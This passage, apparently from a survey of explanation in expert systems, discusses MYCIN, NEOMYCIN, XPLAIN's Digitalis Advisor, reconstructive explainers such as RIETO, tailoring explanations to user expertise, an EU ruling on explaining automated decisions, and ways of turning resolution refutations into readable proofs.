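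In the 1983 version, the tetracycline rule applies to patients under 8 years old. Its text mentions neither the chemical process, in which the drug binds to growing bone, nor the result, which is permanently blackened teeth. Clancey wrote out the missing steps as a chain:

tetracycline in a child → chelation (binding) of the drug in growing bones → discoloured teeth → an undesirable change in the body → do not give tetracycline

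A student could then ask how chelation occurs and which molecules take part, and the answers would soon reach the theory of chemical bonds. Every step in a causal explanation can be split into smaller ones, so somebody has to decide where to stop. Clancey suggested stopping at an idea the reader already has. Most people are satisfied to hear that tetracycline discolours teeth, because they already know that doctors avoid drugs with harmful effects and that people don't want black teeth.

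An explanation may therefore need more general ideas rather than finer detail. In another MYCIN rule, a white blood cell count below 2.5 suggests that *E. coli*, *Pseudomonas* or *Klebsiella* may be causing an infection. Clancey explains this rule by moving from the low count, called leukopenia, to the broader ideas of immunosuppression and a compromised host. A compromised host is prone to infection by bacteria that already live in the body, including gram-negative rods such as the three organisms in the rule. MYCIN could not have produced this explanation because it had no entry for leukopenia and did not record that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

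Clancey wrote a program that produced explanations of this kind for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules on bacterial meningitis. It used a general account of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies there and causes symptoms. For the rule linking alcoholism with pneumococcus, it explained that alcoholics can breathe secretions from the mouth and throat into their lungs and are compromised hosts. The reader still had to know that pneumococcus commonly lives in the mouth and throat and reaches the brain's lining through the blood.

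A false rationale can still help people remember a rule. Medical students learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, which reminded them that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists had discredited that explanation, but the rule still worked. A reader's feeling of understanding is therefore poor evidence that a rationale is true.

Knowing the reason for a rule matters more when someone has to decide whether to break it. If tetracycline is the only drug available for a child with a dangerous infection, a physician who knows that the rule against it is meant to prevent discoloured teeth can see that breaking the rule is better than letting the child die. From MYCIN's text alone, a physician can't distinguish this rule from one that prevents a fatal reaction.

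### When the order has no medical reason

MYCIN establishes that Smith has meningitis before it tests whether the infection is bacterial, because the conditions of Rule 543 come in that order. The people who wrote the rule were following a sensible plan of identifying the general disease before its particular form. MYCIN follows the plan too, but it contains no statement of the plan to show a student.

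No medical plan determines the order in which MYCIN tries different rules. To pursue a goal, MYCIN collects every rule that could reach a conclusion about it and tries them in numerical order, which is the order in which people entered them. MYCIN considers alcoholism before steroids only because Rule 535 concerns alcoholism and Rule 543 concerns steroids, so a student who asks for a medical reason can't be given one. Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, called this order "fixed, but completely arbitrary".

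In one consultation, MYCIN asks the patient's physician about alcoholism, then about infection in hospital, epiglottitis (a throat infection) and a middle-ear infection, and only then about removal of the spleen. Alcoholism and removal of the spleen are both relevant to pneumococcus, so a physician considering that organism would probably ask about them together, but MYCIN doesn't concentrate on one organism at a time. Its trace records the order of the questions accurately but doesn't show whether somebody planned that order or it depended on rule numbers.

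### Rules and clauses that exist to control other rules

Rule 535, which Clancey called the alcoholic rule, concludes that pneumococcus (.3) or *E. coli* (.2) may be causing an infection. Only one of its five conditions is evidence for those organisms.

| Condition in Rule 535 | What it does |
|---|---|
| The infection is meningitis | Limits the rule to one disease, which MYCIN must establish first |
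| Only circumstantial evidence is available | Keeps the rule for cases in which no organism is visible in a culture |
| The meningitis is bacterial | Narrows the disease further |
| The patient is over 17 | Prevents MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic |
| The patient is an alcoholic | Provides the evidence |

The first three conditions set the context. Clancey called the condition about age a screening clause, because it prevents a pointless question. GUIDON had gone wrong because age is evidence in Rule 507 and a screening clause in Rule 535, but MYCIN's rule language expresses both in the same way. When Clancey removed the context and screening clauses from MYCIN's rules, the vast majority had only one condition left.

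Some screens are separate rules. Rules 343 and 395 allow MYCIN to rule out steroids if the patient's defences are normal, which is why MYCIN began with a general question about Smith. Other screens are within a single rule, such as one that checks whether the patient has had surgery and then whether it was neurosurgery. The rule writers had no consistent policy on whether to put such a relation inside a rule or in a separate one.

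Whole rules can also serve as instructions. Rule 092, the rule at the top of a consultation, has three conditions: gather information about cultures and current treatment, determine which organisms in the cultures need treatment, and consider circumstantial evidence for other organisms. If all three succeed, MYCIN determines the best treatment. The rule is a procedure written in if-then form. Changing the order of its conditions would change the whole consultation, although in ordinary logic the order doesn't affect whether they all hold.

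Rule 086 runs only after the other rules about an organism's need for oxygen. If those rules have reached no conclusion and the culture is more than two days old, the rule suggests two types of organism that may be slow to grow. Clancey saw it as an example of a general principle that MYCIN does not contain, which is that when nothing has appeared, one should consider causes that leave no visible sign.

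In *NEOMYCIN*, Clancey and Letsinger (1981) found another unstated principle in 40 pairs of rules. One rule in each pair applies when there is only circumstantial evidence. The other applies when a laboratory has seen an organism, and it gives the circumstantial evidence less weight. A student would have to compare many pairs to discover that they all follow the same principle.

### Four kinds of rationale

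Where a rule does contain medical knowledge, the kind of explanation it needs depends on why it is correct. Clancey identified four kinds of rationale among MYCIN's rules:

- **Identification:** The rule recognises something by its properties. A gram-negative rod that cannot grow in oxygen may be *Bacteroides*.
- **World fact:** The rule uses common knowledge. A male patient is not pregnant.
- **Domain fact:** The rule follows from a medical definition. If a patient swallows a drug that the gut absorbs poorly, the patient has not received it adequately.
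- **Cause:** The rule depends on a process that links its condition to its conclusion, as the steroids rule does.

If a rule is a definition, an identifying property or common knowledge, telling the reader so is usually enough. Causal rules need more explanation, and physicians could not always provide it. Most of MYCIN's causal rules concerned complications, where physicians knew which condition led to which but did not fully understand the circumstances, so even a perfect record of what they knew would have contained gaps.

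The certainty factors in causal rules also combined the strength of the evidence with how important it was to consider a disease when choosing treatment. The .4 for *E. coli* in the steroids rule might therefore partly reflect the danger of leaving *E. coli* untreated. MYCIN's explanation prints the number without separating the two.

### Were the experts' reasons compiled into the rules?

Researchers often described rules like MYCIN's as "compiled" knowledge. The term comes from programming, where a compiler turns a readable program into one that runs efficiently but is hard for people to read. Calling a physician's rule compiled suggests that the physician once reasoned through the steps from tetracycline to black teeth and then condensed them into the rule. If so, an interviewer who kept asking might be able to recover the steps.

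Clancey found that when the researchers asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not explain why the rules were correct. Others gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not describing steps they had consciously followed. Clancey concluded that most of the rules were compiled only in the loose sense that they left out steps ordinary cases do not require, and that their authors had not deliberately put reasoning steps together. For example, chelation works the same way in every child, so a physician need not think about it each time.

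Clancey noted that experts may follow rules based on causal models that are incomplete or that they never learned. A physician who cannot explain a rule may also have once known the reason and forgotten it. Either way, someone building an explanation program may be unable to get the rationale from the person who supplied the rule. Clancey gave no count of the physicians or rules involved, so it is unclear how common this problem was.

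Replacing the rules with a causal model of disease would have let the program use the reasons behind the rules as well as display them, but Clancey thought it would make diagnosis worse. How an organism entered the body helps explain an infection, but physicians often work this out after they have made the diagnosis, too late for it to guide them. They use causes mainly to explain a surprising symptom or to check that a finished diagnosis is coherent. Clancey therefore recommended storing the supporting reasons separately from the rules, even though this would duplicate some of the rules' content.

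### NEOMYCIN: stating the strategy separately

Clancey and Reed Letsinger rebuilt MYCIN's medical knowledge in NEOMYCIN, a program with an explicit diagnostic strategy. Their group began by presenting cases to Tim Beckett, a physician with a reputation as a good teacher, and recording his classes. Clancey (1985), in *Acquiring, Representing, and Evaluating a Competence Model of Diagnostic Strategy*, explained that the group did not want to give a physician another formal language that might distort what the physician knew. Beckett often gave advice that had no medical content. When one student moved too quickly to detailed questions, he recommended a couple of general ones that might open up other possibilities.

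NEOMYCIN expresses such advice as tasks and metarules. A task is a goal in the diagnostic plan, such as testing a hypothesis, and a metarule chooses the next step toward it. Hasling, Clancey and Rennels (1983), in *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*, counted 30 tasks and 74 metarules, none of which mentions medicine. Under one metarule, the program should pursue any unusual causes of a disease. A separate medical knowledge base labels gram-negative rods as an unusual cause of bacterial meningitis. When the program is considering bacterial meningitis, it uses this label to find the rods and can then ask whether the patient is a compromised host. The steroids rule had combined this plan with the medical facts.

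The new program also reasons in a more human order. A stiff neck and a headache can immediately trigger the hypothesis of meningitis, as they might for a physician. The program then checks broader alternatives, such as injury or cancer, and specific kinds of meningitis. MYCIN could work steadily from general categories to specific ones because it covered only a few diseases and its user already suspected one of them.

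WHY and HOW still work in NEOMYCIN, but they move through the tasks. In a consultation about Mary, a 42-year-old with a headache, a stiff neck and nausea, the program asks how severe the headache is. If the user types WHY, it answers that it is trying to characterise the data it has just obtained and develop the list of possible diagnoses. The user can also ask for an abstract version, which explains that the program is asking about a characteristic feature of a recent finding, without mentioning Mary or the headache.

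The same task produces different explanations as the case develops. The program asks about fever because it is testing whether Mary has an infection, and fever is strongly associated with infection. It later asks about granulomas (small clusters of inflamed tissue) because they make tuberculosis more likely. Both questions test a hypothesis, but under different metarules. The program records each task it starts and each metarule that succeeds, along with the disease or symptom involved, and fills in its explanations from that record. WHY gives the condition that made a metarule apply, and HOW gives the metarules' actions. The explanations of strategy are therefore faithful in the same way as MYCIN's explanations of rules.

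Hasling and her co-authors reported that people needed to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate an explanation of strategy, though they gave no figures from their trials. NEOMYCIN also could not explain the order of its metarules or what justified them, just as MYCIN could not for its rules. Clancey admitted in 1986 that the same criticism could be repeated endlessly. For instance, the metarules used two unrelated names for a hypothesis, which caused no trouble in diagnosis, but the explanation program could not detect that both names referred to the same kind of thing.

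The project concentrated on strategy and structure, partly because Clancey thought there was a small enough amount of each to study thoroughly. He wanted to avoid "the bottomless pit of support explanations". None of the expert systems he compared in his 1983 analysis, including NEOMYCIN, stored support in a form it could use to explain a rule.

### Clancey's change of mind about rationales

In 1993 Clancey still accepted the division into strategy, structure and support, but he no longer believed that support could show objectively why a rule was correct. He now called support a design rationale. He argued that a good rationale identifies what was wrong with an earlier version of a rule or model, given how people had used it. People can offer any number of rationales for or against the same rule, depending on their circumstances.

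Tetracycline binds to a child's growing bones, but whether discoloured teeth are a sufficient reason to withhold it depends on how ill the child is and which other drugs are available. Two physicians can therefore accept the same chemistry and give opposite advice. A program that prints the chemistry below the tetracycline rule helps the reader judge the rule but doesn't prove it correct. This view is also consistent with the difficulty physicians had in justifying their rules, since they may have been working out a reason for the first time when someone asked.

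Clancey now regarded the rules as a model that the researchers had helped create. He had once labelled his printout of them "What Mycin Knows", but later decided that a better label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know". If he could start again, he wrote, he would give the original MYCIN to medical students before building any tutor. He would show them cases that it handled well, then challenge them to find patients in the clinic on whose cases it would fail, and to explain why.

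## The Digitalis Advisor: explaining from recorded or rebuilt reasons

Digitalis is a group of drugs, originally extracted from foxgloves, that strengthen and steady the heartbeat. Physicians find the dose hard to set because a poisonous dose is not much larger than a useful one, the signs of poisoning are subtle, and some patients are far more sensitive than others. In the 1970s, Pauker, Silverman and Gorry developed a program at MIT called the Digitalis Therapy Advisor to recommend doses. It lowered the dose for patients with conditions that increase sensitivity to the drug, then revised its advice after the physician reported how the patient responded.

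Swartout (1977), in *A Digitalis Therapy Advisor with Explanations*, described how a digitalis dosing program could explain its methods in English. Its explanations, like MYCIN's, covered what the program did but not why that was good medicine. Clancey had recommended storing such reasons apart from the rules. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, instead had a second program, XPLAIN, write the dosing program from medical facts and general methods and record the reason for each part.

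### What people asked the program

In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the old Digitalis Advisor and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. Some questions were about method, such as how the program had calculated its target for the amount of drug in the body, which seemed low to one user. Others were about reasons, such as why the program recommended a temporary reduction. The patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. A third group concerned the program's questions. One user, asked whether a patient's kidney function was stable, wasn't sure whether "stable" could mean abnormal but unchanging.

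The old program could answer only the questions about method. Swartout meant XPLAIN to answer the questions about reasons as well, but he did not address the third group. He did not formally analyze the recordings, so they don't show how often each kind of question came up.

The simplest way to supply reasons is to write a sentence in advance for each part of the program, but a programmer may later change the code and forget to update the sentence. The old Advisor avoided this problem by translating its own code into English, as MYCIN did, but its explanations lacked reasons because the code didn't contain them.

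### One adjustment, explained twice

High blood calcium was one of the conditions that called for a smaller dose. Calcium and digitalis both increase the heart's automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. If several parts set the pace at once, the heart may go into ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous rhythm disorder.

| User's question | Old Digitalis Advisor | Program written by XPLAIN |
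|---|---|---|
| Why are you asking for the calcium level? | It is beginning therapy. One step in that is to check sensitivities, and it is now checking the one due to calcium. | It is anticipating digitalis toxicity. High calcium also increases automaticity, so, as with low potassium, it reduces the dose if calcium is high. |
| What do you do with the answer? | If the level is above 10, or the patient is receiving calcium intravenously, it sets a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 and adds high calcium to the "reasons of reduction". Otherwise it sets the factor to 1.00 and removes high calcium from the reasons. | If the level is above 11, it multiplies the dose by 0.8. |

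The old program's first answer lists three nested goals, none of which is a medical reason. Its second answer is accurate, but a physician has to work out that a "factor of reduction" means a smaller dose. The list of reasons is bookkeeping that lets the program later report why it reduced the dose.

XPLAIN's answer about calcium is short because the program had just answered the same question about potassium. In that answer, it explained that increased automaticity may lead to fibrillation and that digitalis also increases automaticity. XPLAIN keeps track of what it has told the user, so it mentions the similarity instead of repeating the part about fibrillation.

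The two programs use different numbers, and neither explains them. XPLAIN's medical facts state what causes what, but not how strongly, so XPLAIN prompts the developer for any constant a calculation needs. A physician can therefore learn why high calcium calls for a smaller dose, but not why the dose is reduced by a fifth rather than a quarter. To judge whether a patient already has too much digitalis, the program gives the most specific signs of poisoning a weight of 4, moderately specific signs 2 and non-specific signs 1. On request it prints the formula and defines every term, but it cannot explain why the weights have those values.

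### How XPLAIN wrote the program

XPLAIN keeps facts and methods in separate places. The domain model contains facts, such as that high calcium increases automaticity, and gives no instructions about what to do. Swartout compares these facts with what medical students learn in class in their first two years. The methods, which he compares with what they pick up later by watching experienced physicians, are in a set of domain principles. The principle behind the calcium adjustment has three parts:

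- **Goal:** Anticipate the toxicity of a drug.
- **Domain rationale:** Look in the domain model for a finding that causes a dangerous change which the drug also causes.
- **Prototype method:** If the patient has the finding, reduce the dose. Otherwise keep it the same.

The principle mentions neither calcium nor digitalis. XPLAIN's program writer starts with the goal of administering digitalis and splits it into smaller goals, one of which is to anticipate toxicity. It finds the principle with that goal and searches the domain model for findings that fit the rationale. High calcium, low potassium and damage to the heart muscle all fit because, like digitalis, they can lead to ventricular fibrillation. For each finding, the writer makes a copy of the method with the blanks filled in, such as "if calcium is high, reduce the dose of digitalis". Each copy raises new goals, such as finding out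 whether calcium is high, and the writer treats these in the same way until it reaches basic operations like multiplication. The record consists of the resulting tree of goals and the facts that matched each principle.

To handle patients with both high calcium and low potassium, the writer puts the two checks one after the other, so that the program reduces the dose twice. It first confirms from the domain model that neither condition causes the other, since otherwise the program would reduce the dose twice for one underlying problem. It also confirms that having both conditions is worse than having one. It requires each reduction to be a multiplication, so that no number of reductions can make the dose negative. For a patient with three conditions and a starting dose of 0.25, multiplying by 0.8 three times gives 0.128, while subtracting 0.10 three times would give −0.05.

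To answer "why?", XPLAIN looks up the current step in the record. It states the goal above that step, then the domain rationale with the matching facts filled in, then what the program will do. To hide the bookkeeping from physicians, it uses labels that the developer attaches to steps in the prototype methods. Every copy of a method inherits its labels, so the developer doesn't have to label each step of the finished program.

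XPLAIN can also explain the principle itself. When a user asked the old program how it checked sensitivities, it printed seven steps, six of which had the form "I check sensitivity due to calcium". XPLAIN can instead state that it looks for findings that cause a dangerous change which digitalis also causes, and reduces the dose if it finds one. It then lists the three findings. The general statement takes up no more space than the list of checks, and it shows what the checks have in common.

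### A reason that the running program never uses

Swartout (1981) notes in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* that XPLAIN writes the dosing program once, and not during a consultation. The program doesn't change after that. When a physician enters a calcium level of 13, the program compares 13 with 11 and multiplies the dose of 0.25 by 0.8 to get 0.20. It doesn't use the fact that calcium increases automaticity.

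The explanation is still faithful, but to two sets of steps. The statement that the program reduces the dose corresponds to a step in the consultation, while the reason corresponds to a step in writing the program. That reason is tied more closely to the program's behavior than GUIDON's physician's notes were to MYCIN's conclusions. If a developer deleted the link between calcium and automaticity from XPLAIN's domain model and ran the writer again, the new program would not check calcium. But the record can't show that the domain model is correct. If the model contains a medical error, the program will act on it and the explanation will repeat it.

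Having to state the reasons exposed an error in the old Advisor, which treated myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, as a sensitivity like high calcium and set its factor of reduction to 0.67. When Swartout tried to fit myxedema into the new principle, it failed the test that its effects add to those of the other conditions. According to the medical literature, myxedema slows the removal of digitalis by the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body, but the patient is no more sensitive to it. Myxedema therefore belonged in the part of the program that models how the body gets rid of the drug. The old program's descriptions of the 0.67 step had always been accurate, but they gave nobody a reason to question it.

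XPLAIN did not fully replace the old Advisor. It lacked, for example, the model of how the body removes digitalis and the routines for judging whether the drug was helping. It also could not explain the tests it applied while writing the program, although Swartout conceded that one of them, whether two conditions add to each other's effects, is a medical question. It could not tell a physician how much a recommendation mattered either. If it advised at 11 p.m. that the next dose was due in three hours, it could not add that an earlier dose would do just as well and let the patient sleep. The 1979 trials used the old program, and Swartout reports no trial of the new explanations with physicians.

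### Rebuilding an explanation without the record

Swartout considered whether a program could recover reasons from finished code, which would make it possible to explain software that was not designed to be explained. He thought this would be harder than recording the reasons, because the program would need the same medical knowledge as XPLAIN and more than one set of reasons might fit the code.

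Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, dropped the requirement that an explanation follow the program's own line of reasoning. They argued that an explanation that is little more than a trace suits the engineers who maintain a system much better than its users. Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, had come to a similar conclusion about edited traces. Wick and Thompson also argued that a good explanation often has to reorganise the reasoning substantially and bring in outside knowledge. They therefore treated explanation as a separate problem, to be solved after the system has reached its answer.

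Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, distinguishes the line of reasoning the expert system followed from the line of explanation the user sees. A reconstructive explainer takes some elements of the line of reasoning and looks for plausible connections between them. Wick models this on human experts, who remember only part of how they solved a problem and fill in the rest from textbooks and general knowledge. Wick also suggests that if the system's strategy is too complicated for a particular user, the explainer could even substitute an approach that is easier to understand.

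Wick thought XPLAIN's explanations were excellent but best suited to the people who build expert systems. That second judgment is hard to reconcile with the answer about calcium, which is almost entirely physiology. His criticism applies better to the effort XPLAIN requires, since it can explain a system only if somebody builds the whole system in a particular way from the start.

An explainer can follow the trace closely or loosely. In *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* (1993), Kühn and Birk write that Wick and Thompson's system REX let its developers choose how closely, so that it could serve both maintainers and users. Kühn and Birk's own system, RIETO, explained plans for shaping metal on a lathe, which list the cuts in order with the tool, speed and other settings for each. RIETO ignored the trace completely, so it could explain even a plan written by a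 person.

When a user asks why a setting has a certain value, RIETO searches its knowledge base for rules about that setting. It keeps the rules whose conditions hold for the workpiece and whose conclusions agree with the plan, then shows the one most specific to the case. In one session, the user asks why a cutting tool has an insert of size 15. RIETO shows a rule that medium-sized cuts need a square insert of that size, and when the user asks for its source, RIETO cites a textbook on lathe work. If every applicable rule gives a value other than the plan's, RIETO reports that it can't justify the plan and shows those rules instead.

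### Does a rebuilt explanation deceive the user?

Kühn and Birk raise this objection themselves. They accept it for developers, who need the real trace to find out whether a system works correctly, but they argue that users mostly need to know whether the answer is good. They compare three plans: the one that would work best in practice, the one the planning system produced, and the one for which RIETO has the strongest arguments. The user is misled if the planner's plan or RIETO's plan is far from the best one, but a difference between the planner's plan and RIETO's matters much less. They also expect RIETO's plan to be better than the planner's, because RIETO can apply all its knowledge to one setting at a time, while the planner may have to ignore some of its knowledge to finish. They give no measurements to support this.

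The argument is reasonable for a user who wants to judge one answer and will not use the system again, but much weaker for anyone deciding how far to rely on the system in future. Suppose a faulty digitalis program reduced every patient's dose by a fifth. For a patient with high calcium, a reconstructive explainer could cite the rule about calcium and automaticity. The medical reasoning and the dose would both be correct, but the physician would have no warning that the next patient, whose calcium is normal, will receive too little of the drug. A trace would show that the program had never checked the calcium.

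Swartout was also willing to allow some inaccuracy in explanations. Teachers often begin with a simplified account that is strictly wrong, and he suggested that XPLAIN could do the same by keeping earlier versions of its programs. The old Digitalis Advisor, for instance, made the same reduction for any potassium level below a threshold, while a later version made a larger reduction the lower the level was. An explanation could start with the threshold because it is easier to understand. Unlike Wick, Swartout wanted the program to go on to describe how the newer version differed, but he did not build this feature.

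### Matching the detail to the reader

A record of reasons may still be too detailed for one reader and not detailed enough for another. MYCIN's users could choose a step size by typing a number after WHY, but *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* (Wallis and Shortliffe, 1982) reports that users seldom did so. In the prototype it describes, users rate their expertise from 1 to 10, and the program uses the rating to select which steps to show.

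The developers gave each concept in the knowledge base a complexity score and an importance score. By default, an explanation includes concepts whose complexity is between the user's expertise and two points above it. Asking for more detail raises the upper limit by two points. A concept also appears if its importance is at least two points above the user's expertise, and the first and last concepts in the chain always appear. The program links the included concepts directly and omits the rest.

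The main example is how hyperparathyroidism, overactivity of the glands that control calcium, leads to kidney stones. The last three columns show which concepts the program mentions to different users.

| Concept, from cause to effect | Complexity | Importance | Expertise 3 | Expertise 3, more detail | Expertise 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparathyroidism | 3 | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Raised cyclic AMP (a signalling molecule) | 9 | 1 | No | No | No |
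| More active osteoclasts (cells that break down bone) | 8 | 1 | No | No | Yes |
| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| High blood calcium | 3 | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 | No | No | No |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

High blood calcium is too simple for the user at level 6, who sees it only because of its importance. At level 7 its importance score is no longer high enough, so a user who asked about the whole chain would read about cyclic AMP, osteoclasts and urine, but not about the high blood calcium that connects them. The developers assigned all the scores by hand and hoped that later programs would work them out from the knowledge base.

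Leaving out steps can also hide uncertainty. The user at level 3 reads that high blood calcium causes kidney stones, with no indication that one of the steps behind this claim is weak. The claim replaces three rules, whose certainty factors of .9, .5 and 1 combine to only .45 by MYCIN's arithmetic.

The prototype deals more carefully with rules that reason from an effect back to its cause. One such rule takes a raised level of bilirubin, a product of broken-down blood cells, in the fluid around a fetus as a sign that the fetus's red blood cells are breaking down. When asked why, the program first explains the process from cause to effect. It then warns that the backward inference is less certain, because the mother's blood may have entered the fluid after an injury or an earlier test. It finds these alternatives by searching for other rules with the same effect. But its description of the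 process is stored text that it doesn't reason with, like the notes in GUIDON. Wallis and Shortliffe don't report testing whether readers at any level found their explanation easier to follow.

### Twenty auditors

In a laboratory experiment reported in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) had 20 practising auditors evaluate the conclusions of a simulated expert system that diagnosed problems in auditing. They compared three types of explanation, which they called trace, justification and strategy. They used "justification" to mean the rationale for a rule, such as XPLAIN's point about automaticity.

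Explanations made the system's advice more acceptable to the auditors, and rationales changed their attitudes the most. This supports the view of Clancey and Swartout that rules and traces leave out something users want. But Ye and Johnson measured changes in belief, not whether the auditors could tell a sound conclusion from a faulty one. A rationale may persuade people whether or not the system used it, so the result doesn't show whether XPLAIN's recorded reasons are better than RIETO's rebuilt ones. Ye and Johnson expected their findings to hold in other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. People in those fields would also find it hardest to notice that a convincing explanation was unrelated to how the system reached its answer.

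### A legal duty to explain

In Dun and Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on how much a company must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun and Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. EU data protection law entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

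The court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. A complete trace would therefore fail because it is not concise. The kind of easier line of reasoning that Wick proposed would be concise, but it would not describe the principles the company actually applied.

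## Resolution provers: turning a refutation into a readable proof

MYCIN and the Digitalis Advisor reasoned with statements that people had written, so a physician could at least recognise the wording of a rule. Most automated theorem provers first rewrite the problem in a form that suits a computer, and their proof steps use that form. Such a proof leaves out no reasons, because every step follows from earlier statements. It is hard to read because its order and vocabulary are unfamiliar, and often because it has too many small steps.

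In 1965, J. A. Robinson introduced resolution, a method of proof by contradiction that many provers use. Such a proof is called a refutation.

### A refutation about a busy doctor

Suppose every doctor treats someone, whoever treats someone is busy, and Ann is a doctor. It follows that Ann is busy. To prove this, a resolution prover must first convert the sentences into clauses, which are simple statements, some possibly negated, joined by "or". It also adds the negated goal, "Ann is not busy".

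| Sentence | In logic | As a clause |
|---|---|---|
| Every doctor treats someone | ∀x (Doctor(x) → ∃y Treats(x, y)) | ¬Doctor(x) ∨ Treats(x, f(x)) |
| Whoever treats someone is busy | ∀x (∃y Treats(x, y) → Busy(x)) | ¬Treats(x, y) ∨ Busy(x) |
| Ann is a doctor | Doctor(Ann) | Doctor(Ann) |
| Ann is not busy (negated goal) | ¬Busy(Ann) | ¬Busy(Ann) |

∀x means "for every x", ∃y "there is a y", → "if … then", ¬ "not" and ∨ "or". To make a clause, the prover replaces "if A then B" with "not A, or B", which is true in exactly the same cases. It drops "for every" because each variable in a clause is already read that way.

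A clause can't express "there is", so the prover has to give the "someone" in the first sentence a name. Different doctors may treat different people, so the name has to depend on the doctor. The prover introduces a function f, called a Skolem function, and lets f(x) stand for someone whom x treats. The new clause doesn't follow from the original sentence, which contains no f, but the refutation is still valid, because if the clauses lead to a contradiction, so do the sentences they came from.

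The resolution rule takes two clauses, one containing a statement A and the other containing its negation, and combines what is left of them:

from A ∨ C and ¬A ∨ D, infer C ∨ D

The rule is valid because A is either true or false. If A is true, the second clause can be true only if D is true. If A is false, the first clause can be true only if C is true. If the two versions of A differ in their variables, the prover first looks for values that make them match.

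| Step | Clauses that the prover combines | Values | Result | In English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬Busy(Ann) with ¬Treats(x, y) ∨ Busy(x) | x = Ann | ¬Treats(Ann, y) | Ann treats nobody |
| 2 | ¬Treats(Ann, y) with ¬Doctor(x) ∨ Treats(x, f(x)) | x = Ann, y = f(Ann) | ¬Doctor(Ann) | Ann is not a doctor |
| 3 | ¬Doctor(Ann) with Doctor(Ann) | None | The empty clause | Contradiction |

The empty clause has no alternatives left, so it can't be true, and the assumption that Ann is not busy must be wrong.

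The proof has only three steps, but it has lost most of what made the argument easy to follow. It runs backwards, from Ann not being busy to Ann not being a doctor, and both statements it derives along the way are false. It relies on f(Ann), a person who doesn't appear in the problem. "Every doctor treats someone" has become "x is not a doctor, or x treats f(x)", which doesn't show which half was the condition.

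Lingenfelder (1990) complained in *Transformation and Structuring of Computer Generated Proofs* that almost every research group had its own proof format, so sometimes only specialists in one method could check a proof that method had produced.

### Translating into natural deduction

The obvious remedy was to translate the refutation into a logic closer to ordinary reasoning. Gerhard Gentzen and Stanisław Jaśkowski had devised such logics, known as natural deduction, in the 1930s. Their rules include *modus ponens*, applying a general statement to a particular case, and making a temporary assumption. A natural deduction proof about Ann can start from the three premises and take four steps:

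1. If Ann is a doctor, Ann treats someone. (The first premise, applied to Ann)
2. Ann treats someone. (From step 1, since Ann is a doctor)
3. If Ann treats someone, Ann is busy. (The second premise, applied to Ann)
4. Ann is busy. (From steps 2 and 3)

This version restores the sentences, runs forwards and doesn't need f. A program that translates the refutation line by line doesn't produce it. Such a program assumes that Ann is not busy, applies the second premise to her, infers that she treats nobody, applies the first premise to her, infers that she is not a doctor, notes the contradiction and concludes that she is busy. The argument takes seven steps and still runs backwards. Huang (1999) says in *Translating Machine-Generated Resolution Proofs into ND-Proofs at the Assertion Level* that the usual translation procedure had this weakness. It broke the premises and the conclusion into their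 smallest parts, then derived the theorem through several levels of proof by contradiction. It also used rules of thumb to make the proof more elegant, so its output was hard to predict.

Peter Andrews proposed a translation method in 1980. Ten years later Lingenfelder judged that translation alone tended to make proofs harder to understand, because the results were so long. Mathematicians divide a long proof into lemmas, subgoals and cases, and Lingenfelder looked for such divisions in the structure of the refutation.

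A refutation graph has a node for each clause, with links that join a statement in one clause to its negation in another. The graph for Ann is a chain of four nodes and three links. Because the graph doesn't fix the order in which the prover took its steps, the translator is free to choose a better one. It can use several features of the graph:

- If two parts of the proof share a section of the graph, the translator can turn that section into a lemma.
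- If one link holds two parts of the graph together, it marks a possible subgoal. The middle link in Ann's chain gives the subgoal that Ann treats someone.
- If the proof uses a premise of the form "F or G", the translator can cut the graph between F and G and treat them as separate cases.

If the theorem is "F and G", its negation is the clause ¬F ∨ ¬G, and splitting that clause separates a proof of F from a proof of G. Lingenfelder showed that each piece is still a complete refutation. If the pieces overlap, the translator can copy a small overlap into both proofs, but it should turn a large one into a lemma before splitting the clause. Lingenfelder also noted that case analysis was often the only way to prove that something exists without using proof by contradiction.

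One of Lingenfelder's examples concerns a set S of elements of a group, a structure in which elements can be multiplied and each has an inverse. Whenever x and y are in S, so is x times the inverse of y. The theorem is that S contains the inverse of each of its elements. A mathematician would apply the condition twice. If a is in S, then so is a times its own inverse, which is the unit element e. Then e times the inverse of a, which is just the inverse of a, is also in S. Lingenfelder's program starts with the theorem as the last line of the proof and works upwards. It picks an arbitrary a, assumes that a is in S, and uses the graph to find which application of the condition yields the inverse. The program avoids proof by contradiction and follows a sensible plan, but its proof ends at line 16 because it also spells out every use of "for every", "and" and "if".

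### Assertion-level steps

Xiaorong Huang, who worked in the same research group, concentrated on those extra lines. Huang (1993) observed in *The Presentation of Proofs at the Assertion Level* that each step of a natural deduction proof is easy to understand, but there are too many steps. Programs had been translating these proofs into English one logical step at a time since Daniel Chester's program in 1976. Huang found the results bearable for a proof of fewer than a dozen lines but intolerable for one of several hundred.

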